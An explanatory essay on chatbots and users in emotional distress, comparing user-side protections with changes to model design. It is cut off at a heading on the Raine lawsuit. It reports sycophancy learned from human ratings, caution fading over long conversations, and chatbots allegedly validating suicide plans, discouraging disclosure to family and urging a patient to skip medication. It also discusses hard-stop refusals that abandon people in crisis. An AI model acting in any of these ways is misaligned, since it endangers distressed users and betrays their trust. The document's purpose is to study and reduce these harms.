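# Harm reduction for chatbot users in emotional distress, and whether it can replace safer design

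## Chatbots, people in distress, and the two kinds of protection

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The most widely used chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are general-purpose assistants that people use to write, study, plan and look things up. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer an ongoing personal relationship. People turn to both kinds when they are lonely, panicking or thinking about suicide, although general-purpose chatbots have not had the clinical testing a treatment would need.

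Companies and lawmakers have responded mostly by putting protections around the user, such as crisis line numbers, reminders to take a break, and alerts to relatives. Critics want the chatbots themselves to change, and some families have sued, including the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide, in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The dispute is about how far protections around the user can make up for a chatbot that responds badly to people in distress.

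### How many people

The largest numbers come from OpenAI. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It reported possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high energy, often with little sleep) among 0.07%, and signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT among 0.15%. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same two counts. The share for emotional attachment also works out to about 1.2 million people, but the three counts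 can't be added together because some people fall into more than one group.

ChatGPT has grown since then, to more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and more than 1.2 billion by December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. If the 2025 shares still held, 1.8 million people a week would now show signs of suicidal planning or intent. They may well not hold, because OpenAI has changed its models and the newer users may differ from the older ones. The company also warned from the start that its estimates could shift materially as its methods improved.

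The share of conversations that involve mental health also depends on the definition used. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. Only 1,317 (0.21%) met their strict definition, which required a real, identifiable person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem. Their loose definition included anything that touched on mental health and matched 30,394 conversations (4.90%), 23 times as many. I would not rely heavily on either number.

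Human reviewers checked a sample and found that about a third of the conversations the classifier had flagged were not about mental health. A public collection may also hold few of the conversations that people most want to keep private. The gap between the two definitions matters more, because it helps explain why OpenAI calls such conversations extremely rare while Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, reports that 72% of teenagers have used chatbots as companions. McBain and colleagues recommend counting crisis conversations, requests framed in clinical terms, and the much larger number of conversations about feelings and relationships separately, because each needs different safeguards.

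Surveys give higher figures. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. The share was 28% among those under 30 and 30% among those without health insurance. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) puts use for emotional support at one adult in ten. Among Americans aged 12 to 21, 19.2% used chatbots for mental health advice in 2025, an estimated 8.2 million people, according to KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026), a news report on a study in *JAMA Pediatrics*. Nearly two-thirds of those young users had told nobody, which any protection that relies on a parent or friend has to take into account.

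### Why they choose a chatbot

Some people turn to chatbots because care is too expensive or hard to get. KFF found that 19% of adults who had used AI for questions about physical or mental health named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Among those with household incomes below $40,000, 32% did. Eighteen percent of all these users had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, as did 38% of those under 30. Nearly half the world's population lives in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people, according to *Between Help and Harm*, an evaluation of how language models handle mental health crises.

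People cite convenience more often than money, though. In the KFF poll, 65% cited wanting quick information or support as a major reason. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) questioned 73 Belgian psychology students who had used chatbots this way. Of these students, 63% cited constant availability as a reason, and 19.2% mentioned that chatbots were free or cheaper than professional help.

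Shame is also part of why people turn to chatbots. Almost half of the Belgian students (46.6%) found it easier to talk to a chatbot than to a real person, and a third valued the anonymity. The sample is small and its members took part for course credit, so these percentages will not carry over to the general public. PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* describes a Gallup poll on AI and health in which roughly two in ten users had been too embarrassed to talk to a person, and a similar share had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider. Some people evidently use a chatbot alongside professional care without disclosing it. Of the 73 Belgian students, 42 were in therapy or had been, and 35 of those 42 had not told their therapist about the chatbot.

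Some people also fear what will happen if they tell somebody. When crisis-line staff judge that a caller is in imminent danger, they may send the police or an ambulance, a step known as active rescue, and the caller may end up in a psychiatric hospital against their will. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, report that some people who have lived through suicidal crises avoid helplines for this reason. They also describe particular worry among minority groups at higher risk of police violence. This testimony comes from consultations and does not show how common the fear is, but it helps explain why someone might choose a chatbot instead. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that reported users to the police over self-harm.

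### How a reply comes about

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a statistical system that has learned patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to continue a given text. It produces a reply in roughly four steps.

1. The user sends a message. The software joins it to the earlier messages in the conversation, to standing instructions from the company and, if the product has a memory feature, to notes from past conversations.
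2. The model processes all of this and generates a reply a small piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it.
3. Separate filters may check the user's message, the draft reply or both. A filter of this kind, known as a guardrail, can block the reply, change it or add to it.
4. The app displays the result, along with anything else its designers have put on the screen, such as a banner or a button.

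A company can intervene at any of these points, and Saltz and Leibowicz sort the possible interventions into three layers. The model layer covers what the model has learned to do. Developers adjust this by training the model further on examples of good and bad replies, and by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. Training can also introduce faults. People who rate sample replies tend to favour agreeable ones, so a model that learns from their ratings can become sycophantic, meaning that it validates users whether or not they are right.

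The product layer is everything the user sees and interacts with, including how an app presents a crisis line and whether it interrupts a long session. Commercial aims can conflict with safety here, because the safest design may make it harder for a team to meet its targets for keeping conversations going.

The policy layer consists of the company's rules and the people and programs that apply them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes an example. Staff reviewed conversations in which a user planned to hurt someone else and could refer an imminent threat to the police, but the company did not refer self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. The company could change that rule without changing the model.

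The layers do not always belong to one company, because many apps run on a model that another firm built. Meta, for instance, gives developers who build on its Llama models a filter that recognises suicide and self-harm content, and the developers decide whether to switch it on.

### Suicidal thoughts and the limits of prediction

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide. Clinicians often grade it with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which has five levels. At the first level, called passive ideation, the person wishes to be dead or not to wake up. The other four levels are active ideation. At the second, the person has general thoughts of killing themselves. At the third, they have considered a method but do not intend to act. At the fourth, they have some intention to act, and at the fifth, they also have a worked-out plan. The scale covers suicidal behaviour, such as preparations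 and attempts, separately. Self-injury without any wish to die is distinct from both, although it raises the risk of later suicide attempts.

OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which are towards the top of this range. Somebody who writes only that they wish they would not wake up may not be counted. The number of ChatGPT users with suicidal thoughts of any severity is therefore probably higher than 1.2 million a week, but how much higher is unknown.

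People also move between grades in both directions, and Saltz and Leibowicz point out that this can happen within a single conversation. A high grade is a poor predictor of who will die. Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre in the United States, estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The best predictors are earlier suicide attempts and self-injury, and a chatbot usually has no record of either.

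The rarity of suicide makes the problem worse. Suppose that one person in 10,000 will die by suicide during some period, and that a test gives the right answer for 99% of those who will and 99% of those who will not. Among a million people, 100 will die, and the test will identify 99 of them. It will also flag 9,999 people who will not die, so roughly one alarm in a hundred will be correct. No known test for suicide comes close to 99% accuracy. OpenAI similarly says that its systems have to tolerate false alarms to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations.

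Mistakes in judging a person's risk can do harm in either direction. A person whom a clinician labels low-risk may act on thoughts they never voiced, and a person labeled high-risk may undergo forced treatment after the crisis has passed. For this reason, some mental health professionals doubt that sorting individuals by risk is appropriate at all. Noticing what a person has said and responding to it is a more modest task, though automatic systems make errors in that too.

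Gatekeeper training teaches ordinary people, such as teachers, colleagues and neighbours, to help someone who may be suicidal get support. One common course is QPR (question, persuade, refer), which its supporters compare to CPR training. Trainees learn to ask directly whether the person is thinking of suicide and whether they have a plan, to persuade them to accept help, and to connect them to someone who can provide it. They do not diagnose or treat anyone. During the Partnership on AI's consultations, one participant asked whether chatbots might be thought of as gatekeepers. A chatbot can ask about suicide and supply a phone number, but it can't sit beside the person while they make the call, as a human gatekeeper can.

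### Harm reduction, and who has to act

In public health, harm reduction means lowering the damage a behaviour does without requiring the person to stop it. The standard example is the syringe programme, which prevents infections by giving sterile equipment to people who inject drugs, whether or not they promise to quit. For chatbots, the aim is to make confiding in them less dangerous while accepting that people will keep doing it. Saltz and Leibowicz use the term more loosely to mean preventing suicide, self-harm and other immediate harms, which they treat as inseparable from promoting well-being.

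The public-health definition of harm reduction would cover both a banner with a crisis number and a model that has learned to respond better, since both let the user keep chatting. Distinguishing the two requires asking who must act before the protection has any effect, which the definition does not specify.

A user-side measure works only if the user, or someone near the user, acts. A crisis referral, which is a reply or banner that points to a crisis line, an emergency service, a clinician or a trusted person, helps only if the user gets in touch. A break reminder helps only if the user takes a break. The trusted-contact feature that OpenAI announced in February 2026 works only if an adult user names a contact in advance and the contact responds to the notification.

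A developer-level fix changes the system's default behaviour for everyone, through training, memory, session design, business aims or terms of access. When OpenAI retrained its default model in 2025 to stop affirming delusional beliefs, users got the new behaviour without having to find a setting or heed a warning. The distinction concerns who has to act, so a developer-level fix may still work badly, and a well-used crisis line could easily do more good than clumsy retraining.

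The three layers do not determine which kind of protection a measure is. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line (988 in the United States). That training changes the model for everyone, but the protection it offers is a phone number that somebody still has to call.

Guardrails fall between the two kinds because they detect danger automatically, but the protection that follows may still depend on the user. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its classifiers automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training. If a classifier catches such a reply, even a user who ignores every warning never sees it, so the guardrail works much like a developer-level fix, although the underlying model is unchanged. Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm also detects risk automatically, but it triggers a crisis banner in Claude, and a user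 who scrolls past the banner gets no protection from it.

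## The case for protecting users at the point of use

Supporters of crisis referrals, guardrails, warnings and chosen contacts include safety teams at AI companies, suicide-prevention organisations and clinicians whose patients already use chatbots. Few of them think these measures make a chatbot safe. They argue that distressed people will keep confiding in chatbots whatever happens to the underlying models, and that help should be available when they do.

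### Why start with the user

Clinicians already see this use in their practices. In an April 2026 survey of 1,242 US psychologists, more than three-quarters said their patients were discussing AI in therapy, according to the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. Of those surveyed, 35% had patients who used AI as an additional mental health professional. Although 54% felt comfortable with some patients using chatbots, 93% had concerns about certain patients doing so. Only about 6% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, so those interested in the subject may be over-represented.

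The clinical guide *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* starts from the fact that patients already use chatbots. The clinician's immediate task is to find out what the patient wants from the chatbot, whether they use it safely, and whether it is replacing professional care. Telling patients to stop could easily backfire, because disapproval would give them another reason not to tell their therapist about their chatbot use. Most of the Belgian students in therapy had already kept theirs from their therapist.

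These measures are also quick to introduce. A banner or filter sits outside the model, so a company can add one without retraining the model. A small firm that builds on another company's model can do the same. The details are easy to adapt to each country. OpenAI, for example, refers people to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an international directory of helplines elsewhere.

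This approach also has precedents. Search engines have shown crisis numbers for more than a decade. In Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself, describes her team's work with Facebook and Instagram on resources for people who posted about suicide. These included coping steps, encouragement to contact friends and family, and a link to the crisis line.

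Some user-side measures take longer. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring alerts to a contact the user chooses, and it began releasing them nine months later, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

Supporters also want to preserve access. For some young people and other vulnerable users, a chatbot may be the only private or psychologically safe outlet, according to the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a chatbot which refuses all talk of mental health could abandon people in a crisis and lose the chance to direct them to help. This supports referrals that leave the conversation open, not a hard stop in which the chatbot supplies a crisis number and declines to continue.

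User-side measures let users choose whether to call and whom to involve. Arthur Evans, the association's chief executive, praised OpenAI's opt-in alerts for "preserving their choice and autonomy". People who avoid helplines because they fear the police or involuntary treatment may accept help only if they have that control.

The clinical argument is that human contact helps protect people against suicide. Psychologists use the term "protective factors" for things that make an attempt less likely even in someone who has suicidal thoughts, such as supportive relationships, coping skills, reasons for living and access to care. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that these are more than the absence of risk factors. A person can be depressed and recently bereaved and still have strong protection from friends and family, and other people can help to build up that protection. A chatbot that gets someone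 to ring a friend is helping to strengthen one of these factors.

Whiteside says timing matters because people in a suicidal crisis focus narrowly on escaping pain and forget that they are unlikely to feel this strongly in a few days or even a few hours. She therefore argues that chatbots should act "more like bridges" than like therapists. She would have a chatbot first judge how urgent the situation is. If someone planned to act that day, it would offer to connect them to 988 and suggest steps to lower their distress during the call. It should push users harder to contact another person when they are more distressed.

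A direct handoff works only if crisis staff are available to take it. Whiteside wants chatbot companies to give some of their funding to crisis services so that staff can do this. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* likewise asks companies to provide a "warm handoff", in which the system connects the person directly to a crisis service instead of just giving them a number. In February 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that did this for suicide or self-harm, so the strongest version of the case depends on a measure that the main companies had not yet built.

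OpenAI adds an engineering argument for what it calls defence in depth, in which several imperfect barriers together can stop more than any one of them alone. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply in one of every 1,000 risky conversations, and a filter catches nine in ten of those replies. Users would then see a dangerous reply in only one of every 10,000 risky conversations. This calculation assumes that the filter catches the replies the model gets wrong at least as well as it catches any others. A long, indirect conversation may well defeat both the model's safeguards and the filter, in which case the filter adds much less protection.

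### What the main companies do

Saltz and Leibowicz compared six companies' public documents in February 2026. The table condenses what they found.

| Company and chatbot | Stated approach to suicide and self-harm | Protection in the product | Age measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Reduce sycophancy, such as agreement with hopeless thoughts, and check for it with automated audits | A classifier triggers a crisis banner | Adults only |
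| DeepSeek | No mention in the terms of use | No public safety framework | Terms refer to each country's age laws |
| Google (Gemini) | Redirect high-risk messages to crisis resources without continuing the conversation | A filter for dangerous content, including self-harm | Parental controls for those aged 13 and under |
| Meta (Llama) | Forbid use for suicide or self-harm and give developers a filter | Blocking or banners, if the developer enables them | A separate policy for teenagers |
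| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Acknowledge feelings and direct users to professional care | Grounding exercises and access to a crisis line | Extra protections for teenagers |
| xAI (Grok) | Treat self-harm as a critical harm and forbid its promotion | Crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent | Ages 13 and over, with a children's mode |

Five of the six had a public policy, and most gave users crisis resources. They differed more in what else they offered. ChatGPT offered grounding, a therapy technique in which people steady themselves by paying attention to their surroundings, for example by naming things they can see, touch and hear. Google's stated policy was only to redirect the user.

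However, a stated policy does not always match what users see. When Saltz and Leibowicz collected replies to a question about self-harm that month, Gemini offered coping techniques as well as sources of support. Its filter may not have rated the question as high-risk, or the policy may describe only part of the product.

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (June 2026) sorted companies' responses into six common kinds. Practices ranged from crisis-line referrals to therapeutic techniques such as grounding. The organisation listed problems that companies share, including what to do when a user does not want a handoff and would rather keep talking to the AI. Rules in different countries may also contradict one another or require measures that no evidence supports.

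Since February, OpenAI has added the opt-in alerts for adults, which extend an existing system of alerts to parents. In May, it announced changes to help ChatGPT notice risk that builds up gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). ChatGPT also refuses to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and suggests breaks during long sessions, though only the second of these is a user-side measure.

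### Plans that patients and clinicians write in advance

Patients can also set up their own protections, ideally with a clinician's help. The most detailed proposal is *Delusions by design*, a 2025 paper by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues. It followed news reports of people who developed delusions during heavy chatbot use, and it sets out a four-part framework for people vulnerable to psychosis.

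1. Personalised instructions are standing orders to the chatbot. The patient writes them, and the chatbot's software applies them to later conversations. Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, lists what they might contain: subjects that featured in past delusions, early signs of a relapse, and permission for the chatbot to step in gently if those patterns return.
2. Reflective check-ins would presumably be pauses in which the user takes stock, for instance of how they have slept and how certain an idea has come to feel.
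3. Digital advance statements adapt a document already familiar in psychiatry, in which a person sets out while well how they want others to treat them if they become ill. Here the person specifies how the chatbot should behave. They might include an "anchoring message", a note to themselves for the chatbot to display when they seem to be losing their hold on reality.
4. Escalation safeguards concern what happens when gentle intervention is not enough. They need the developer's cooperation, since a patient can write down a nurse's number but cannot give the chatbot a way to ring it.

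An invented example shows how the parts might fit together. A woman has had two episodes of psychosis. While she is well, she and her community nurse write this statement and save it in her chatbot's settings:

> I have had two episodes of psychosis. Before each one I slept very little for several nights and began to think that news headlines contained messages for me. If I write about hidden messages, please don't help me look for them. Ask how I have been sleeping, remind me that I asked you to raise this, and show me my note: "You have felt this certain before, and it passed. You don't have to work it out tonight. Ring someone who knows you." If I carry on, urge me to ring my nurse or my sister.

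Some months later, after three bad nights, she asks the chatbot to find a pattern in the week's headlines. The software sends her statement to the model along with the request. If the model follows the statement, it declines to look for a pattern, asks about her sleep and displays the note. Without the statement, the same request could look like a word puzzle. The best reason to try the idea is that a general filter can't detect that headlines are a warning sign for this particular woman.

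The plan could fail in several ways. The model may not recognise the request she had in mind, or may stop following the statement as the conversation goes on. She could delete the statement once she believes the messages are real, or open a different chatbot that does not have it. A company would also hold her psychiatric history in its records. Personal instructions can also make a chatbot less safe. Whiteside reports that suicidal people share scripts online that ask a chatbot never to refer them to professionals.

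Morrin and his colleagues said in 2025 that patients and clinicians should urgently help design and trial such protocols. In a July 2026 conference abstract, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues still described the safeguards as proposals, called for research on protective strategies, and reported no trial results.

The closest evidence comes from simulations. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared six language models across 4,200 conversations in which simulated users expressed distress with or without a delusion. The models recognised distress equally well in both cases but differed in whether they acted on it. When the researchers prompted the models to assess the user for delusions and gave them explicit guidance, two measures of safety improved. This makes it plausible that written instructions can improve a model's replies. But the researchers supplied the guidance and the users were artificial,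 so the study did not test whether a patient's own statement would prevent a relapse.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who spent several hours a day with a chatbot. The chatbot had reinforced his distrust of his medication and encouraged him to skip doses. His clinicians talked with him about the harm to his health rather than debating whether the chatbot was right. In four weekly sessions, they also explained how language models work and why they tend to agree with users.

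Together they wrote a safety plan in which he would delete his chat history, switch off the chatbot's memory, use the chatbot only for short supervised tasks and rely mainly on an in-person peer group for support. Over about three months his delusions became less intense and he used the chatbot less. He had also switched from tablets to a long-acting injection, which meant he could no longer skip daily doses, so the case cannot show how much the plan contributed.

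Morrin's approach uses the chatbot to help prevent relapse, while this plan removed most of its role. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, another case report, also suggests that clinicians explore a plan to restrict chatbot access during acute illness. The two approaches may suit different times. Someone who is well could write instructions for the chatbot that include when they want to stop using it altogether. Until somebody runs a trial, though, clinicians have little basis for deciding when that should be.

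### Advice for users, and where it conflicts

Most people who confide in a chatbot have no such plan, and professional bodies offer them simpler advice. The American Psychological Association says chatbots may support ongoing treatment but should not replace a qualified professional. It asks users to tell their clinician which tools they use. It also lists signs of over-reliance, such as preferring the chatbot to people, hiding its use or spending too much time with it. Users who notice chatbot use interfering with their life, work or safety should seek professional help.

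The association published a more practical guide with its 2026 survey. It advises users to check any mental health information with a health practitioner, ask the chatbot for strategies that match research-backed therapies, and prompt it to challenge their thinking. It also advises them not to let chatbot use cut into sleep, work, study or time with other people. eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health* lists organising one's thoughts and preparing for an appointment among the acceptable uses.

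This advice is sensible for someone who is coping fairly well and has a clinician to consult, but less so for others. Many users have no clinician, and a person developing psychosis will have trouble noticing it. Asking the chatbot to challenge them may help users counter its sycophancy, but those who most need a challenge may be the least likely to ask for one.

The advice also conflicts in places. Syracuse University's *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health*, which explicitly takes a harm-reduction approach, recommends against using AI for emotional support but describes it as helpful for "general guidance one might typically seek from a friend". A student upset after a break-up could reasonably read this as either permission or a warning. The university clearly says that AI is not an appropriate place to discuss suicidal thoughts, because its safeguards and confidentiality may be inadequate.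 OpenAI, by contrast, trains ChatGPT to respond supportively when users raise the subject.

Privacy advice conflicts with the use of advance statements. The American Psychological Association urges extreme caution about sharing sensitive information with a chatbot and tells users to leave out identifying details, but a useful advance statement consists largely of sensitive information. The association also wants developers to limit chatbots' memory so that users do not come to feel they are in a continuous relationship. Morrin's framework, however, requires the system to keep at least the patient's instructions. A company could meet both aims by storing the statement but not the conversations, though users would still have to trust it with their history.

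### What supporters concede

OpenAI calls its opt-in alerts "one of several layers" and says they do not replace professional care or crisis services. It also admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT may point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer its training should have prevented. Its filters have also let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

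Clinicians who favour these measures also ask for more. Whiteside and other suicide-prevention specialists commended OpenAI for its safety training, parental controls and age prediction, but she calls such steps "not nearly enough". Saltz and Leibowicz note that an instruction to call 988 is not a safety plan, which a clinician and patient work out together to cover warning signs, coping strategies, supportive people and access to dangerous means. Morrin and his colleagues want developers to build in detection of psychotic content before they deploy chatbots widely, which no patient can do by giving a chatbot instructions.

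Evans, who endorsed OpenAI's alerts, said in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* that companies "have to pay more attention" to users whose conditions put them at greater risk. In its advisory, his association gives pages of advice to users, parents and clinicians, but insists that the most vulnerable should not bear the burden of navigating unregulated chatbots. It asks developers to supply crisis contacts, but also to curb sycophancy, make chatbots seem less human and stop them from validating delusions.

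## The case for changing the system itself

Bereaved families and their lawyers, several state attorneys general and some researchers think the main danger is how chatbots behave by default. In their view, a crisis line number can do little for someone whose chatbot has spent weeks agreeing that life is hopeless, and only the company that built the chatbot can protect all users from that. In the *First Amended Complaint* in *Raine v. OpenAI*, Edelson PC, the law firm representing the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, called his death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of OpenAI's choices. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for other families, blames "deliberate design decisions" that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

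People who argue for changing the system itself point to how companies train models, what happens in long conversations, what memory features carry into later ones, and the commercial pressure to keep people chatting.

### How approval becomes flattery

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, trace sycophancy to a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In outline, it works like this:

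1. The developer has the model write several replies to the same message.
2. People rate the replies for quality and safety.
3. The developer usually trains a second program on those ratings, so that it can predict how people would score replies nobody has read.
4. The developer adjusts the model, over and over, so that its replies earn higher scores.

A chatbot can learn to flatter users without anyone asking for it, because raters, like most people, enjoy hearing that they are right. Suppose someone writes that all their friends have turned against them. One reply sympathises and agrees, while another sympathises and asks what happened. If raters prefer the agreeable reply 55% of the time, the program trained on their ratings learns to score agreement slightly higher. Training the chatbot on those scores can then push it to agree in far more than 55% of such conversations, because agreeing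 gets the higher score every time.

Dohnány and colleagues call this a proxy failure. Developers want replies that serve a person well over months, but a rating measures how a reply felt at the moment of reading. The difference matters a great deal to someone who has concluded that nobody cares about them, and much less to someone who wants help with a cover letter.

The user's next message then reflects the model's agreement, and the model builds on that message. To test for such a loop, the researchers ran 300 simulated ten-turn conversations between two copies of a small OpenAI model, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other playing a chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. However, no real people took part, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six characters, some of which encouraged paranoia. The experiment shows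 that the loop can occur, but not how often it does.

### One update, hundreds of millions of users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days, users were posting examples of the chatbot overpraising bad ideas, and on 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The new version had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update.

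Roughly 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. They got the new behaviour, and later its withdrawal, without choosing either. A crisis banner or break reminder would not have corrected the behaviour. This is a very clear example for supporters of redesign, because the fault recurred across users at once and the repair required nothing from them. But the fault was itself a change to the model, made by a company that thought it was improving the product, so developer-level fixes can go wrong on the same scale.

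Edelson PC quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence about the chatbot Adam used. OpenAI was describing the April update, which came out two weeks after Adam died. The admission shows that OpenAI's training could produce severe sycophancy, but only separate evidence could show whether the earlier version had the same fault, and how badly.

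### What a long conversation does to caution

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. It did not explain why, but one possible reason is the way a model generates text.

Safety training makes a cautious reply likely in situations that resemble the training examples, many of which are short. By the 300th message, the model is continuing hundreds of earlier messages in a particular tone. Models pick up such patterns without further training, an ability known as in-context learning. If the conversation reads like one between close confidants, the model is most likely to continue in the same tone and less likely to turn suddenly cautious. Any lapse in caution then becomes part of the text that shapes the next reply. In a very long conversation, the software may also drop the oldest messages to make room, and these can include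 an early mention of suicidal thoughts.

Dohnány and colleagues argue that ordinary safety testing is poorly suited to finding this problem. Developers often test models on fixed sets of short simulated conversations, but real conversations can go on for days. Filters screen for overtly harmful replies, so they can also miss a gradual drift in which no single message stands out.

The law firm Edelson PC cites figures that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. By the firm's account, GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single message. When the tests had several rounds of messages, it scored 73.5%, failing about one time in four. The multi-round tests may also have been harder in other ways, in which case length explains only part of the drop.

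Long conversations would be riskier even if a model's caution never weakened. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous reply to one risky message in 1,000, and that each reply is independent of the others. Somebody who sends 377 such messages, the number of Adam's messages that OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged for self-harm, has a 31% chance of receiving at least one dangerous reply. A failure rate that looks excellent in a test of single messages may be far too high for the people who confide in a chatbot most.

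### What memory carries forward

ChatGPT used to start each new conversation without any information from earlier ones. The memory feature changed that, and OpenAI turned it on by default in the version Adam used.

A woman having a bad week might tell a chatbot that only it understands her, and the software might save a note of this. If she asks for birthday ideas two weeks later, the model would receive the note with her request and might suggest a quiet evening at home with the chatbot. If she replies that this is exactly what she needs, the software could save that too. Her loneliness would have influenced the reply even though she never mentioned it in the second conversation, and a sycophantic model would be especially likely to build on it.

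Edelson PC alleges that GPT-4o stored Adam's values, beliefs and influences and used them to keep him engaged. The lawyers also allege that its memory held his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". They argue that any reasonable system would have treated the accumulated record as an emergency, so part of their complaint is that the system did too little with what it had stored. OpenAI was researching how ChatGPT could respond appropriately when someone had expressed suicidal intent in an earlier chat, which requires the system to keep some information between chats.

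Switching memory off would therefore remove a possible safeguard as well as a risk. The harmful loop is plausible given how the software works, but the evidence that it has hurt people comes mostly from individual cases such as this one.

### When use is the measure of success

Companies commonly choose between two versions of a product by testing each on a sample of users. If they compare the versions by counting messages or return visits, they can choose one that deepens dependence without intending to.

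Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. Of these, 990 send ten messages a week each, or 9,900 in total, and ten heavily attached users send 1,000 each, or 10,000 in total. A new version leads those ten to send 20% more, which adds 2,000 messages, but slightly irritates the others, who send 5% fewer, a loss of 495. Total use rises by about 8%, so a team that judges versions by total use releases this one, even though most users like it less and the ten who were already attached have become more so. According to his parents, Adam eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day with ChatGPT, several times as many as the heavy users in this example.

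*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 accuse it of deliberately working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) likewise says that OpenAI's models are "designed to manipulate users' emotions".

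In August 2025, OpenAI wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention," and said it cared more about being genuinely helpful than about time spent or clicks. This makes some commercial sense, because subscribers on a flat monthly fee pay no more for sending more messages, and the company pays for the computing power behind every reply. Edelson PC answers that emotional reliance wins market share, and that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year.

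Internal records of what OpenAI's teams measured, and which results they used to decide on a launch, would do more to settle this than either side's public statements. But intent may matter less for safety than it does in court. The April update became sycophantic because OpenAI gave weight to what users approved of, and a company can do that without caring how long they spend chatting.

Dohnány and colleagues also cite two studies from OpenAI and MIT in which heavy chatbot use was associated with loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, mainly among the most isolated participants. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so these studies don't establish that the chatbots made them lonelier. But they suggest that a company that rewards heavy use will tune its product disproportionately to people who are already isolated.

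### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. According to his parents' lawyers, he was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts by late autumn, and from January 2025 it gave him information about suicide methods. They allege that it also validated his plans, helped with them and discouraged him from telling his family. His use rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours in March. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents found the conversations when they searched his devices.

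Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company. Their claims include negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

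#### The change of rules

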